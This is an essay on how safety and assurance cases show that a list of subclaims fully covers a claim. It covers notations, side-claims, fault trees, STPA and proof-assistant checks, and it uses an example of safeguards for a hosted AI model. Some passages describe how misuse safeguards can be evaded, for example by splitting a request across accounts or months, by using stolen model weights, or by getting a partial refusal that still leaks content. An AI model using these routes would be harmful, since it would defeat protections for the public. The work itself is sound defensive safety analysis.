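# Completeness in safety cases: when a list of subclaims or safeguards covers the whole claim

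## What a safety case is and how it divides a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-056 requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. The ministry's guidance for its own projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats that wording and distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which a project team starts at the concept stage and maintains while the equipment is in service. The report summarizes the case at a given milestone. Engineers call a case for another property, such as security, an assurance case, and it has the same structure.

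Nobody can directly test the claim "this reactor is acceptably safe". A safety case therefore divides this top-level claim into smaller subclaims, and divides those in turn, until each is narrow enough to settle by a test or an analysis. The step from a claim to the subclaims directly beneath it is called a decomposition. If a decomposition leaves something out, every subclaim can be true and the top-level claim still false. A list of subclaims is complete if the claim above them (their parent) must be true whenever they all are.

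### From mining law to AI models

Early safety law dealt with one danger at a time. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. New legislation then required every seam to have at least two outlets. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) gives this as an example of how legislators used to write specific hazards and their remedies into law. Such a rule can prevent a repeat of a past accident but does not address new kinds of accident.

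The British nuclear industry took a different approach after the Windscale accident of 1957. Its engineers wrote narratives that explained a plant's design and the reasons for it, and legislation introduced in 1965 made such documents compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued for a similar approach across all industries, in which those who create a risk would be responsible for controlling it and regulators would set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the UK drafted rules for hazardous sites. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led the European Community to require safety reports. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in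 the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but without a comparison group this is weak evidence that safety cases caused the decline.

Safety cases did not at first include an explicit argument. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it. They decided that the case must contain an argument explaining how the evidence meets the goals. For years afterwards this argument was written in prose and was hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, complained in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases just to find the reasoning. Diagrams were adopted to solve this problem, and two styles are still in use.

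AI developers began adopting safety cases in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the founding papers justified borrowing the method by its use in older industries. A more pressing reason was that models were approaching dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model cannot do anything dangerous can show this with test results, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls an inability safety case. Once the model has a dangerous capability, the developer must argue from safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recounts that both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting models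 at or near that point by 2025, and describes the existing evidence about safeguards as a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think AI safety cases have lost much of what the method involves in other industries. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that firing birds at it is one step among many. AI safety cases tend to start from a finished model and argue that nobody has found a serious problem with it. The criticism is fair against a case that rests on pre-release tests. It has less force against Clymer and colleagues' example, which also starts from a finished model but has a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) keep attacking after release, and requires the developer to respond within about a month when the forecast risk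 approaches the limit.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting earlier, while the model is still in training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

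### One small argument in two notations

A control system with three known hazards is enough to show the parts. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm. The example comes from the user community of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the two diagram styles, and Rushby rewrites it as text. Without a second branch about software, it runs:

- Top-level claim: the control system is acceptably safe to operate.
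  - Decomposition: over each hazard, assuming that H1, H2 and H3 are the only ones.
    - Subclaim: the developer has eliminated H1. Evidence: a formal verification.
    - Subclaim: the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year. Evidence: a fault tree analysis.
    - Subclaim: the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. Evidence: a fault tree analysis.

A formal verification is a mathematical proof about a model of the design. A fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could produce it, which lets the analyst compute a probability. The three subclaims are leaves, which means they rest directly on evidence and are not divided further. A real case would have many levels between the top claim and the leaves, and most subclaims would be divided further. Even in this example, the fault trees contain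 assumed failure rates for software, and Rushby's revised version supports those rates with claims about how strictly the developer built each protection system.

The numbers also show why the assumption in the second line matters. If the three leaves are true, the listed hazards together have a probability of at most about one in a thousand per year. An unlisted fourth hazard, H4, with a probability of one in a hundred per year would be about ten times that limit, and every leaf would still be true.

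Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Diagrams in the two notations look similar except for the shapes and the direction of the arrows.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or subclaim | goal (rectangle) | claim |
| Decomposition | strategy (parallelogram), which the author may omit | argument, with a justification for the step |
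| Evidence | solution (circle) | evidence |
| What the decomposition takes for granted | assumption (oval marked "A") | side-warrant |

GSN and CAE differ in what an author must write between a claim and its subclaims. In GSN, the strategy describes how the argument proceeds, for instance "argument over each identified hazard". Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, contrasts this with CAE, where the author must explain why considering just these hazards is enough. That explanation supports what may be called the side-claim, the extra claim that the decomposition is legitimate and above all that its list is complete. A GSN author can give the same explanation, but the notation makes it easy to omit. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains, defines an assumption as "an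 intentionally unsubstantiated statement" and gives as an example that all credible hazards have been identified. A GSN author can therefore put the statement on which the whole decomposition depends in an assumption oval, without any supporting argument or evidence.

When a GSN author draws two subclaims under a claim, the author asserts that the two together are sufficient to establish it. SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. Rushby worries about how people read the diagram, rather than about the diagram itself. If the author leaves out the strategy because the step looks obvious, different readers may fill the gap with different reasons, and nobody will notice that they disagree.

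Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of an AI safety case drawn in CAE. The case links its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. Both notations allow such a direct link, though it is discouraged in CAE. For a claim this broad, a reader would mostly want to see the missing argument.

### A hosted model with three layers

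A safety claim can be divided by things other than hazards. The CAE method's list includes dividing a system by component, function, operating mode and phase of life. For example, an author might argue that an aircraft system is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between the two, or that a reactor is safe in operation and has a safe disposal plan. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list omits hazards, since dividing by hazard is among the most common approaches. The subclaims don't have to say the same thing about each part that the parent claim says about the whole. A system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take no more than 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and whatever connects them takes less than the remaining millisecond.

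With deliberate misuse there are more ways to divide, and an AI example shows them best. Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers. Customers open accounts, send requests and receive answers, and never hold a copy of the model. The top-level claim is that no malicious user gets seriously harmful help from it. The developer relies on three safeguards, all of which also appear in the longer list that Clymer and colleagues give for their hypothetical AI assistant:

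- Refusal training. The developer trains the model to turn down requests that would help someone cause large-scale harm.
- Filters on inputs and outputs. A classifier, which is a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks each request before it reaches the model. Another reads the request and the answer together. Either can block the exchange and log it.
- Monitoring of accounts. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then to a warning and a ban. In the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

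Each safeguard is a layer, one of several meant to stop the same harm. Clymer and colleagues also include identity checks, payments for reported jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and daily patching of known vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore have used two layers or six instead of three.

An author can divide the top-level claim in several ways. One is by hazard, with a subclaim for each dangerous thing the model might do, such as writing working attack code or supplying the missing steps of a weapon recipe. Another is to use the threat model, the stated account of who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and by which routes. The author might then write separate subclaims for an amateur, a trained specialist and a well-funded team. The author can also divide the claim by pathway, meaning a single route from a starting condition to harm.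 For example, a user might ask outright, pass the request off as coursework, or split it into innocent-looking pieces sent from several accounts. A division by layer has a subclaim for each safeguard about how well it works.

Each subclaim in a list of hazards covers a different part of the harm, whereas the three layers of safeguards all act on the same harm. A developer can't sensibly claim that any one layer stops all of it. How much the layers stop together depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail on the same requests, and working this out is partly a matter of calculation.

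The safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines several of these divisions. Its top-level claim is that the assistant does not increase a given class of risk, measured as expected harm, above a threshold *T*. This is weaker than a claim about what "no malicious user" can do. Three subclaims support it. The first is that the assistant can pose risks of that class only by helping novices along a single named pathway. The second is that risk along that pathway stays below *T* when the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards stay in place and keep working. The case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. Almost all the testing concerns the named pathway. The first subclaim has to rule out risk from experts,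 richer groups and every other pathway, so the whole case is only as strong as the reasons for believing that subclaim.

The same holds for the hosted model. The developer may have good evidence for every layer: the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a large test set, the filters catch most of what gets through, and the monitoring team bans persistent offenders within days. A regulator could accept all these results and still not know whether to accept the top-level claim, because they don't show whether the three layers together are enough, or against which threats.

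## What it takes for a list of subclaims to be complete

Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, reduce the usual safety argument to the premise that the developer has mitigated all identified hazards and the conclusion that the system is safe. The conclusion also covers any hazards the developer has not identified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter version of CAE in which the author has to add a claim that closes this gap between premise and conclusion, and support it like any other claim.

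### The side-claim

In Assurance 2.0 a decomposition has a parent claim, a list of subclaims, usually a side-claim, and a written justification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the relation between them as a formula. In words:

- the side-claim implies that (the subclaims together imply the parent claim).

By elementary logic this is equivalent to:

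- (the side-claim and the subclaims together) imply the parent claim.

Both lines rule out exactly one situation, the one in which the side-claim and all the subclaims are true but the parent is false. The second line also shows that the side-claim is logically another subclaim. It has its own name because it concerns the whole list rather than any one item. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) derives the same result for assumptions. The argument depends on a statement in a GSN assumption oval as much as on any of the subclaims.

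For the control system with three hazards, the parent claim and the subclaims stay as they were, and the author adds two parts:

- Side-claim: H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, and the argument considers them in combination as well as one at a time.
- Justification: the author's explanation of why all this implies the parent claim.

Here the justification follows mostly from the definition of a hazard, since the system can cause harm only through one. If the list contains every hazard, and the limits on them add up to an acceptable risk, the system can be unacceptably unsafe only by exceeding one of those limits. The justification therefore depends almost entirely on whether the side-claim is true.

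Suppose an engineer discovers H4. The formula is still correct, because its conclusion depends on the side-claim being true. But the side-claim is false, so the author can no longer conclude that the system is safe, and knows which part of the case to reopen.

Other decompositions need other side-claims. An author who divides a claim by component must show that the claim "distributes" over the components, meaning that it is true of the whole system if it is true of each part. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells authors who cannot make the subclaims imply the claim to flag the step and treat it with special care.

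### Four things "complete" can mean

A safety case relies on descriptions of the system, such as design drawings, hazard logs and threat models. Bloomfield and Rushby call these descriptions "models", by which they don't mean AI models. Calling a list of subclaims complete can mean four different things, and a list can be complete in any three of these senses without being complete in the fourth.

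**The list covers every item in the model.** Suppose the design drawing of the 10-millisecond system shows a data bus connecting the three subsystems. The author measures the subsystems at 9 milliseconds in total but forgets the bus, which takes another 3. The drawing and the measurements are accurate and the delays add up as expected, but the system takes 12 milliseconds. This is the easiest omission to catch, because a reviewer or a program only has to compare the list with the drawing.

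**The model must cover what can actually happen.** Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system designed to tolerate any two faults because no mission is expected to have more. The safety case's author could prove one subclaim each for missions with no faults, one fault and two faults. These subclaims cover every case in the model, but a third fault could still occur. A model can also become wrong over time, as when advances elsewhere make an encryption key too short.

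Comparing documents will not catch this kind of failure, because the mismatch is between a document and the world. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) treats "the assumptions correctly describe the world" as a separate claim from the claim that the system meets its specification. He thinks near-complete foresight is credible only when both the system and its surroundings are predictable. Traditional aircraft systems qualify because they operate among well-understood physics, simple devices and trained crews. The hosted model from the previous section is a harder case. Its developer might assume that nobody outside the company has a copy. A thief with a copy would not face the filters or the account monitoring, and testing those layers would not reveal the problem.

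When subclaims cover separate parts of a system, the list is complete only if the property shown for each part still holds when the parts are combined. Adaptive control, in which the control system adjusts itself during flight, was implicated in the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, which killed its pilot. Rushby attributes the trouble to how adaptive control behaved when other parts had failed, since one of the plane's control surfaces had lost 80% of its effectiveness. A safety case that treated the control system and the damaged surface separately could have had two true subclaims and a false parent claim.

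Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim for hazards covers combinations for this reason. Three hazards can combine in only four ways, but twenty can combine in more than a million. Nobody can write a subclaim for each combination, so the safety case needs a general argument, for instance that no hazard makes another more likely or more harmful. This argument is harder to make for some properties than for others. Delays add, and so do upper limits on probability, because the chance that at least one of several hazards occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related. Harm need not add, since two failures that are each survivable can be fatal together.

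**Every leaf has evidence.** A test oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the claim that a test process is sound has three subclaims: the oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. Suppose these are the only things that matter, and the evidence for the oracle is extensive validation against the previous version of the system, whose requirements have since changed a little. For the changed requirements, the validation results would look the same whether or not the oracle was sound, so the leaf is unsupported even though it has a document attached.

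Missing evidence is a different fault from a missing subclaim, although Bloomfield and Rushby also call a case with unsupported claims incomplete. Rushby observes that after an embarrassing failure, officials and the press usually blame inadequate testing. More testing can help when the evidence for a subclaim is weak, but more tests of the protection against H1 will not make up for a missing subclaim about H4.

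For the parent claim to be true whenever all the subclaims are, the list has to cover everything in the model, the model has to cover everything relevant in the real world, and the property has to hold for the whole whenever it holds for each part. A side-claim should therefore include all three conditions. For example, "H1, H2 and H3 are the only entries in the hazard log" includes only the first, that the list covers the model.

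### Does the step have to be deductive?

A step in an argument is deductive if true premises guarantee the conclusion. It is inductive if the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could overturn it. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a survey of proposals to put assurance arguments into formal logic, describes the pattern that most safety arguments follow. The premises are that the team did an adequate job of identifying hazards and that every identified hazard is acceptably managed. The conclusion is that all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute this conclusion without refuting either premise, so the step is inductive.

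Bloomfield and Rushby want steps between claims to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Rushby gives two reasons. The first is that safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time, and for a deductive step they only have to check whether the subclaims imply the parent claim. The second is that an author who labels a step inductive admits to a gap. Rushby argues that if the gap is insignificant, the author could have called the step deductive, and if another part of the case deals with the gap, nobody can check the step on its own.

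The second reason concerns the size of the gap. Write the inductive step as:

- p1 and p2 and … and pn suggest c.

Some missing premise *a* would turn it into a deductive one:

- *a* and p1 and p2 and … and pn imply c.

If nobody can imagine such an *a*, Rushby says, the original step was a fallacy. If the author knows anything about *a*, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. If the author knows nothing about it, nobody can estimate how much doubt it represents. Every inductive step therefore contains an unstated doubt, which a written side-claim makes explicit.

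I find the last part of this too strong on its own terms, or rather Rushby's own examples do not fit it.

Engineers can estimate how often a gap in a list matters without knowing what the list omits. If they later had to add a hazard to one in twenty of the lists that a method produced, they can put the chance that its next list is incomplete at roughly one in twenty. Rushby cites the historical effectiveness of hazard analysis as evidence for the side-claim. The argument for writing the side-claim is that reviewers can then see where to apply such an estimate.

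Graydon objects that the side-claim does not remove any doubt. An author could make the usual argument deductive by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified", but in his view this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". If an unlisted hazard then caused an accident, investigators would find a false premise instead of a weak inference.

Rushby answers the general objection that arguments over hazards are inherently inductive. He writes that the added subclaim "is not a trick", because the developer must have done some hazard analysis to obtain the list. There is therefore evidence of which method the team used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. He concedes that, strictly speaking, every assurance case is inductive because nobody is omniscient. But he claims that all the doubt now lies in the steps from evidence to claims, where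 people have tools for weighing it.

So the two sides agree that adding a side-claim doesn't change the amount of doubt. A reviewer who sees a one in ten chance that a hazard is missing should see the same chance with or without the side-claim. The two sides disagree about whether moving the doubt into a side-claim is useful, and that depends on the side-claim's content.

Any premise that makes the step from subclaims to parent claim deductive has to imply "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent". An author can add that sentence as a premise and make the step valid without asserting anything new. Adding "nothing is missing" is hardly better. A reviewer should therefore give no credit for deductive form alone. Bloomfield and Rushby even have a use for an empty side-claim like these. While a case is unfinished, a tool could attach "something missing here" to a step, with no evidence, as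 a reminder that the step needs work.

Compare three side-claims for the control system:

- Nothing is missing from the argument.
- H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards.
- Every hazard arises from a failure of one of the nine parts in the design drawing, or from two such failures together, and the team examined all of these.

A reviewer can refute the second side-claim by naming a fourth hazard, but the claim doesn't help the reviewer find one. A reviewer can challenge the third by asking whether there is a tenth part, whether the system can cause harm when every part works as designed, or whether three parts can fail at once. Graydon's objection is decisive against the first side-claim but has little force against the third, because answering those questions can reduce the doubt as well as move it.

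### Objections from philosophy and from practice

Philosophers of argument have an older version of this dispute. Deductivists hold that a good argument must be deductively valid, and some of them repair arguments that fall short by supplying missing premises. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize this approach, and Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted the term "with pride". In a later comment on *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, Govier still resists deductivism, pointing out that a clear and cogent reconstruction of an argument may not accurately represent the original.

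That is a serious problem for anyone interpreting another person's argument. It matters less to the author of a safety case, who can decide what the argument will be. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point when they reply that they are concerned with structured assurance arguments, not informal argument in general. Godden argues in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy* that reconstructing an argument as deductive is justified only if the arguer is aiming at the deductive standard, or ought to be. A developer who adopts Assurance 2.0 is aiming at that standard. A regulator who adds a side-claim to a developer's case may be attributing a promise the developer never made, and would do better to ask whether the developer accepts the side-claim.

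Graydon raises the practical objection that formal logic can shrink the audience for a safety case, which managers, operators and maintenance engineers also need to understand. This objection applies to writing claims in symbols but not to deductive steps in plain English, and Graydon himself treats whether to use symbols and whether to use deduction as separate questions.

Other engineers would keep inductive steps and give the reasons for trusting them in a separate "confidence" argument alongside the main one, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest in a proposal that Rushby discusses. Michael Holloway of NASA used a confidence argument when he reconstructed the reasoning behind an aviation software guideline. Rushby opposes separate confidence arguments because nobody can tell when an author has supplied enough confidence claims, so authors are tempted to add more just in case. A deductive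 step gives the reviewer a definite question to answer.

Building a whole case from deductive steps may also be too difficult. Rushby replies that assurance is hard, and that inductive arguments that look easier only hide the difficulty. Authors can also choose intermediate claims that make the argument manageable, much as mathematicians choose lemmas for a proof. Rushby suspects that this will work better for claims that software is correct than for claims that a system is safe. Both he and Graydon call for experiments. The twenty papers in Graydon's survey contain few explicit claims that formalisation brings a benefit, and no substantial evidence for any of them, so support for deductive steps rests on argument for now.

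### What supports the side-claim

A side-claim needs support like any other claim. For a decomposition over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby say evidence of "a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, performed diligently" might be enough. The side-claim is about which hazards exist, but this evidence is about how people looked for them.

Their own treatment of evidence makes the distance between the two visible. They distinguish a claim about what somebody measured from a more useful claim that the measurement is supposed to support. Applied to hazard analysis, the measured claim is that a competent team used method X correctly and found H1, H2 and H3. The useful claim is that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. Getting from one to the other takes another step, and that step needs a side-claim too:

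1. H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, because a competent team used method X and found no others.
2. This follows only if method X finds every hazard in systems of this kind. The support for that is its record on earlier systems.
3. The record is relevant only if this system resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and if the earlier ones ran long enough to expose whatever the method missed.

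An author could continue, since "in the ways that matter" refers to another list that might be incomplete. The third line is in effect an argument by analogy. *The Problem of Missing Premises* explains that some philosophers think every analogy has a missing premise that would make it deductive, while others think analogy is a distinct type of argument. On either view, somebody has to judge whether the systems are similar enough.

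Bloomfield and Rushby limit the regress by moving much of it out of the safety case. They discuss an example of Holloway's in which a father wants to know if his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Each part is sensible, but the choice of these four needs a justification. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop a separate theory of young men's driving, with statistics and risk factors, and have the case refer to it. The case would then need side-claims that the theory is credible and that it fits Tim. The credibility claim would rest on such things as who wrote and reviewed the theory and how it has been applied before. Specialists are better placed than the father to say what belongs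 on the list, and other families can reuse their work, but the father still has to trust that the specialists left nothing out.

At some point the author has to stop breaking claims into subclaims. In Assurance 2.0, the author can stop when people judge the evidence strong enough to accept a claim as settled. The author can also mark the claim as an assumption, which counts as finishing the branch but adds no support.

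Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. By itself, a record of diligent work does poorly on this test, because a careful team that overlooked H4 would have held the same meetings and signed the same forms as a careful team with nothing to overlook. The record does make careless omissions less likely, and it shows that the team used the method in the way that earned the method its reputation. Most of the support for completeness has to come from that reputation.

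A method's good reputation is weak evidence that it hasn't missed a rare hazard. Suppose method X missed the same hazard at ten plants, the hazard causes an accident at each plant once in a thousand years on average, and the plants have run for twenty years. There is about an 82% chance that none of them has had such an accident yet, so a clean record is likely even though the method missed the hazard. A clean record is much better evidence against a missed hazard that causes an accident at each plant every ten years, because that hazard would almost certainly have caused one by now.

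Completeness is harder to justify for new kinds of system, because there is little record to cite. A developer who lists the routes by which people might misuse an AI model cannot point to decades of similar lists that proved complete. Bloomfield and Rushby add that AI systems may lack the structure and design that could provide reasons for believing claims about them. Diligent analysis of such a system can support the claim that a competent team looked in certain places and found these routes, but it gives much less support to the claim that there are no others.

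An author in this position can weaken the parent claim, which Rushby notes is logically equivalent to adding the missing premise. The argument keeps its subclaims but concludes only that the system is acceptably safe or there is a hazard that is not on the list. The subclaims establish no more than this until somebody supports the side-claim.

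## Lists that are complete by construction

For some lists, an author can prove the side-claim instead of relying on the record of a hazard analysis method. The simplest such list has two entries, a statement and its negation. For example, an author may claim that a single exchange with the hosted model gives the user no seriously harmful help. The input filter either blocks the request or does not, so an author who establishes the claim in both cases has covered every possibility. *The Old Decompose Proof Command*, a documentation page for the specification language TLA+, gives the general rule. If an assumption amounts to "P1 or P2 or … or Pn", a proof that starts from it splits into n proofs, one for each case.

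Further yes-or-no questions divide the exchange more finely:

- The input filter blocks the request.
- The input filter passes the request, and the model refuses it.
- The model does not refuse, and the output filter blocks the answer.
- The output filter does not block the answer either.

These cases cover every request anyone could type. The claim is easy to establish in the first three because the user receives no answer. The last case is the hard one, where the author still has to show that harmful answers are rare enough.

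The wording of the negative cases matters. If the author replaces "the model does not refuse" with "the model answers in full", a reply that declines the request and then gives half the recipe falls under neither case.

### Time, parts and boundaries

Dividing a claim by date also leaves no gaps, because every moment is before launch, between launch and withdrawal, or after withdrawal. But a claim that holds within each period may not hold across all of them. A user who collects one piece of a weapon recipe each month could have all of it within a year, even if nobody received a complete recipe in any single month.

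If a system runs indefinitely, its safety case can use induction with two subclaims: the system starts in a safe state, and every step it can take from a safe state leads to another safe state. Together, these cover every step, however long the system runs. A search that finds no fault in the first 50 steps doesn't show that later steps are safe.

A list of components can be complete if the design is closed, meaning that the drawing contains every part and connection and nothing else affects the system. With nine parts there are nine single failures and 36 pairs of failures, and a program can check that the safety case has a subclaim for each of the 45. Such a list can go out of date when the design changes. Suppose an engineer proves a property of a processor separately for each of its instructions, and a colleague later adds another instruction. The old proofs are still valid, but the property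 may now be false. A program that checks the proofs against the instructions in the current design file would detect the missing proof.

An author can also draw a boundary around a system and consider everything that crosses it. A controller with no memory and two eight-bit inputs has 65,536 input combinations, and a computer can try them all. Nobody can try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^47 requests of just ten tokens.

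A safety case can list the channels across the boundary instead of the inputs. Engineers can make that list complete by building a firewall that drops all traffic except on the listed connections. The proof then covers anything that has to pass through the firewall, but not an employee who copies the model onto a disk.

### A fault tree worked through

A fault tree applies the same reasoning to combinations of failures. Suppose a pump fills a tank, and a sensor reports when the tank is full. A controller should then switch the pump off. If it doesn't, a backup relay that reads the same sensor should do so. The top event, meaning the unwanted outcome that the tree has to explain, is "the pump keeps running after the tank is full", written T. The tree stops at three basic events, which the analyst does not break down further:

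- S: the sensor fails to report that the tank is full.
- C: the controller fails.
- R: the relay fails.

The pump keeps running only if both ways of stopping it fail. The controller's way fails if S or C occurs, and the relay's way fails if S or R occurs. Therefore:

- T = (S or C) and (S or R)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations:

- T = (S and S) or (S and R) or (C and S) or (C and R)

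"S and S" is just S. The next two combinations both contain S, which is enough by itself, so the analyst can drop them:

- T = S or (C and R)

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {S} and {C, R}. We can confirm that there are no others by checking all eight combinations of the three events occurring or not occurring. The pump keeps running in the four combinations that include S and in the one where C and R occur without S. It stops in the other three.

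The cut sets also prevent a mistake in the calculation. Suppose that each time the tank fills, S has a probability of one in a thousand, C and R each have a probability of one in a hundred, and the three are independent. The top event then has a probability of about 1.1 in a thousand. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor and treated the two ways of stopping the pump as independent would multiply their failure probabilities and get about 1.2 in ten thousand, which is nine times too low.

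The algebra proves that every combination of S, C and R that causes the top event contains one of the two minimal cut sets, but not that S, C and R are the only causes. If the controller and the relay act through the same switch, and its contacts can weld shut (call this K), the correct formula is T = S or (C and R) or K. The original derivation is valid but omits this way for the pump to keep running. The tank can also overflow while the pump is off, for instance if rain gets in, but the analysis doesn't cover this because the chosen top event excludes it.

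So the completeness proof holds only within the model. Software can find the minimal cut sets of fault trees too large to work out by hand, but someone still has to justify the top event, the basic events and the connections between them.

### The four categories in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead of failed parts. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then asks how each command could lead to a hazard. In the hosted model, the monitoring team is a controller and "suspend this account" is one of its commands. STPA has four categories of unsafe control action:

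| Category | Example for "suspend this account" |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | A user who keeps seeking weapon instructions stays active |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The team suspends a poison-control desk during an emergency |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The suspension comes after the user has the last missing step |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The suspension lapses after a day and the user resumes |

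Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the method's handbook, regard these categories as exhaustive. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it gives one, the command is either unsafe in itself or would have been safe at another time or for another duration.

A command is either given or not, so those two cases leave no gap. The rest of the argument requires a broad reading of "giving the command leads to a hazard", one that includes a brake command with too little force and any other unsafe command whose fault is in neither its timing nor its duration.

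The categories cover the ways a command can be unsafe, but not the situations that make it unsafe, so an analyst may never think of the poison-control desk. If the diagram omits the command "restore this account", nobody will ask the four questions about it. A correct command may also have no effect, such as when the servers keep accepting a suspended user's old session. STPA addresses this in a later step, where the analyst looks for causes. The categories do guarantee that the analyst asks the same questions about every command in the diagram, but only experiments can show how many hazards people find by asking them.

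### Decompositions that a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, used one called Lean to check decompositions. They started from templates that Torin Viger and colleagues had published the year before, in which a claim has a set X and a property P and means that every member of X has P. An author can divide such a claim in two ways:

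- Property decomposition keeps the set and replaces P with several properties that together imply it.
- Domain decomposition divides the set into parts and makes a claim about each.

Murphy and colleagues wrote a theorem in Lean for each template, giving the conditions under which the subclaims imply the parent claim. Both theorems require the decomposition to be "justified". The theorem for domain decomposition also requires it to be "complete", since a member of X that falls in none of the parts could lack the property.

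For the control system with three hazards, X would be the set of all its hazards and P would be "acceptably controlled". Lean can confirm that, if the list is complete, the subclaims about H1, H2 and H3 imply the parent claim. To remove that condition, the author has to prove that X contains only H1, H2 and H3. This is possible when X is the set of entries in a design file. The author could also make the proof trivial by defining X as H1, H2 and H3, but the definition would then hide the assumption that the system has no other hazards.

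Property decomposition leaves the set whole, so the question of missing members does not arise. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a vending machine that must not restart unless a payment has come first. One of their proved rules is that "comes before" is transitive, so it is enough to show that payment comes before serving and that serving comes before a restart. Their software searches a catalogue of about 30 such patterns for a stored proof that fits the author's decomposition, so the author does not have to write Lean code.

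Even here, the formula may not express what the owner wants. A machine that took one payment on the day it was installed and has served free drinks ever since would satisfy it, because a payment came before every drink.

*PLACIDUS* (2024) includes an example that turns this kind of doubt into subclaims. The parent claim is about a system's behaviour, and the evidence comes from model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for violations of a property. The parent has four subclaims:

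- The model represents the system's behaviour.
- The formal specification correctly expresses the intended property.
- Model checking found no violations.
- The verification procedure is sound.

Model checking directly gives evidence for only the third. The first two concern how the mathematics relates to the machine and to what people want from it, and searching the model cannot establish them.

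Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call a case "supported" if every decomposition is sound and every item of evidence is adequate for its claim. By that definition, a flawless proof about an inaccurate model does not make a case supported, as long as the case includes the subclaim that the model is accurate.

Formalising a case this way takes a lot of work, as *PLACIDUS* acknowledges. Murphy and colleagues do not think it realistic or even desirable to formalise a whole case, and recommend formalising only the fragments that use deductive reasoning. *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, applies the method to two safety case studies from the literature. This shows that the method is usable, but not that it finds omissions a careful reviewer would miss.

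### Arguments that software generates

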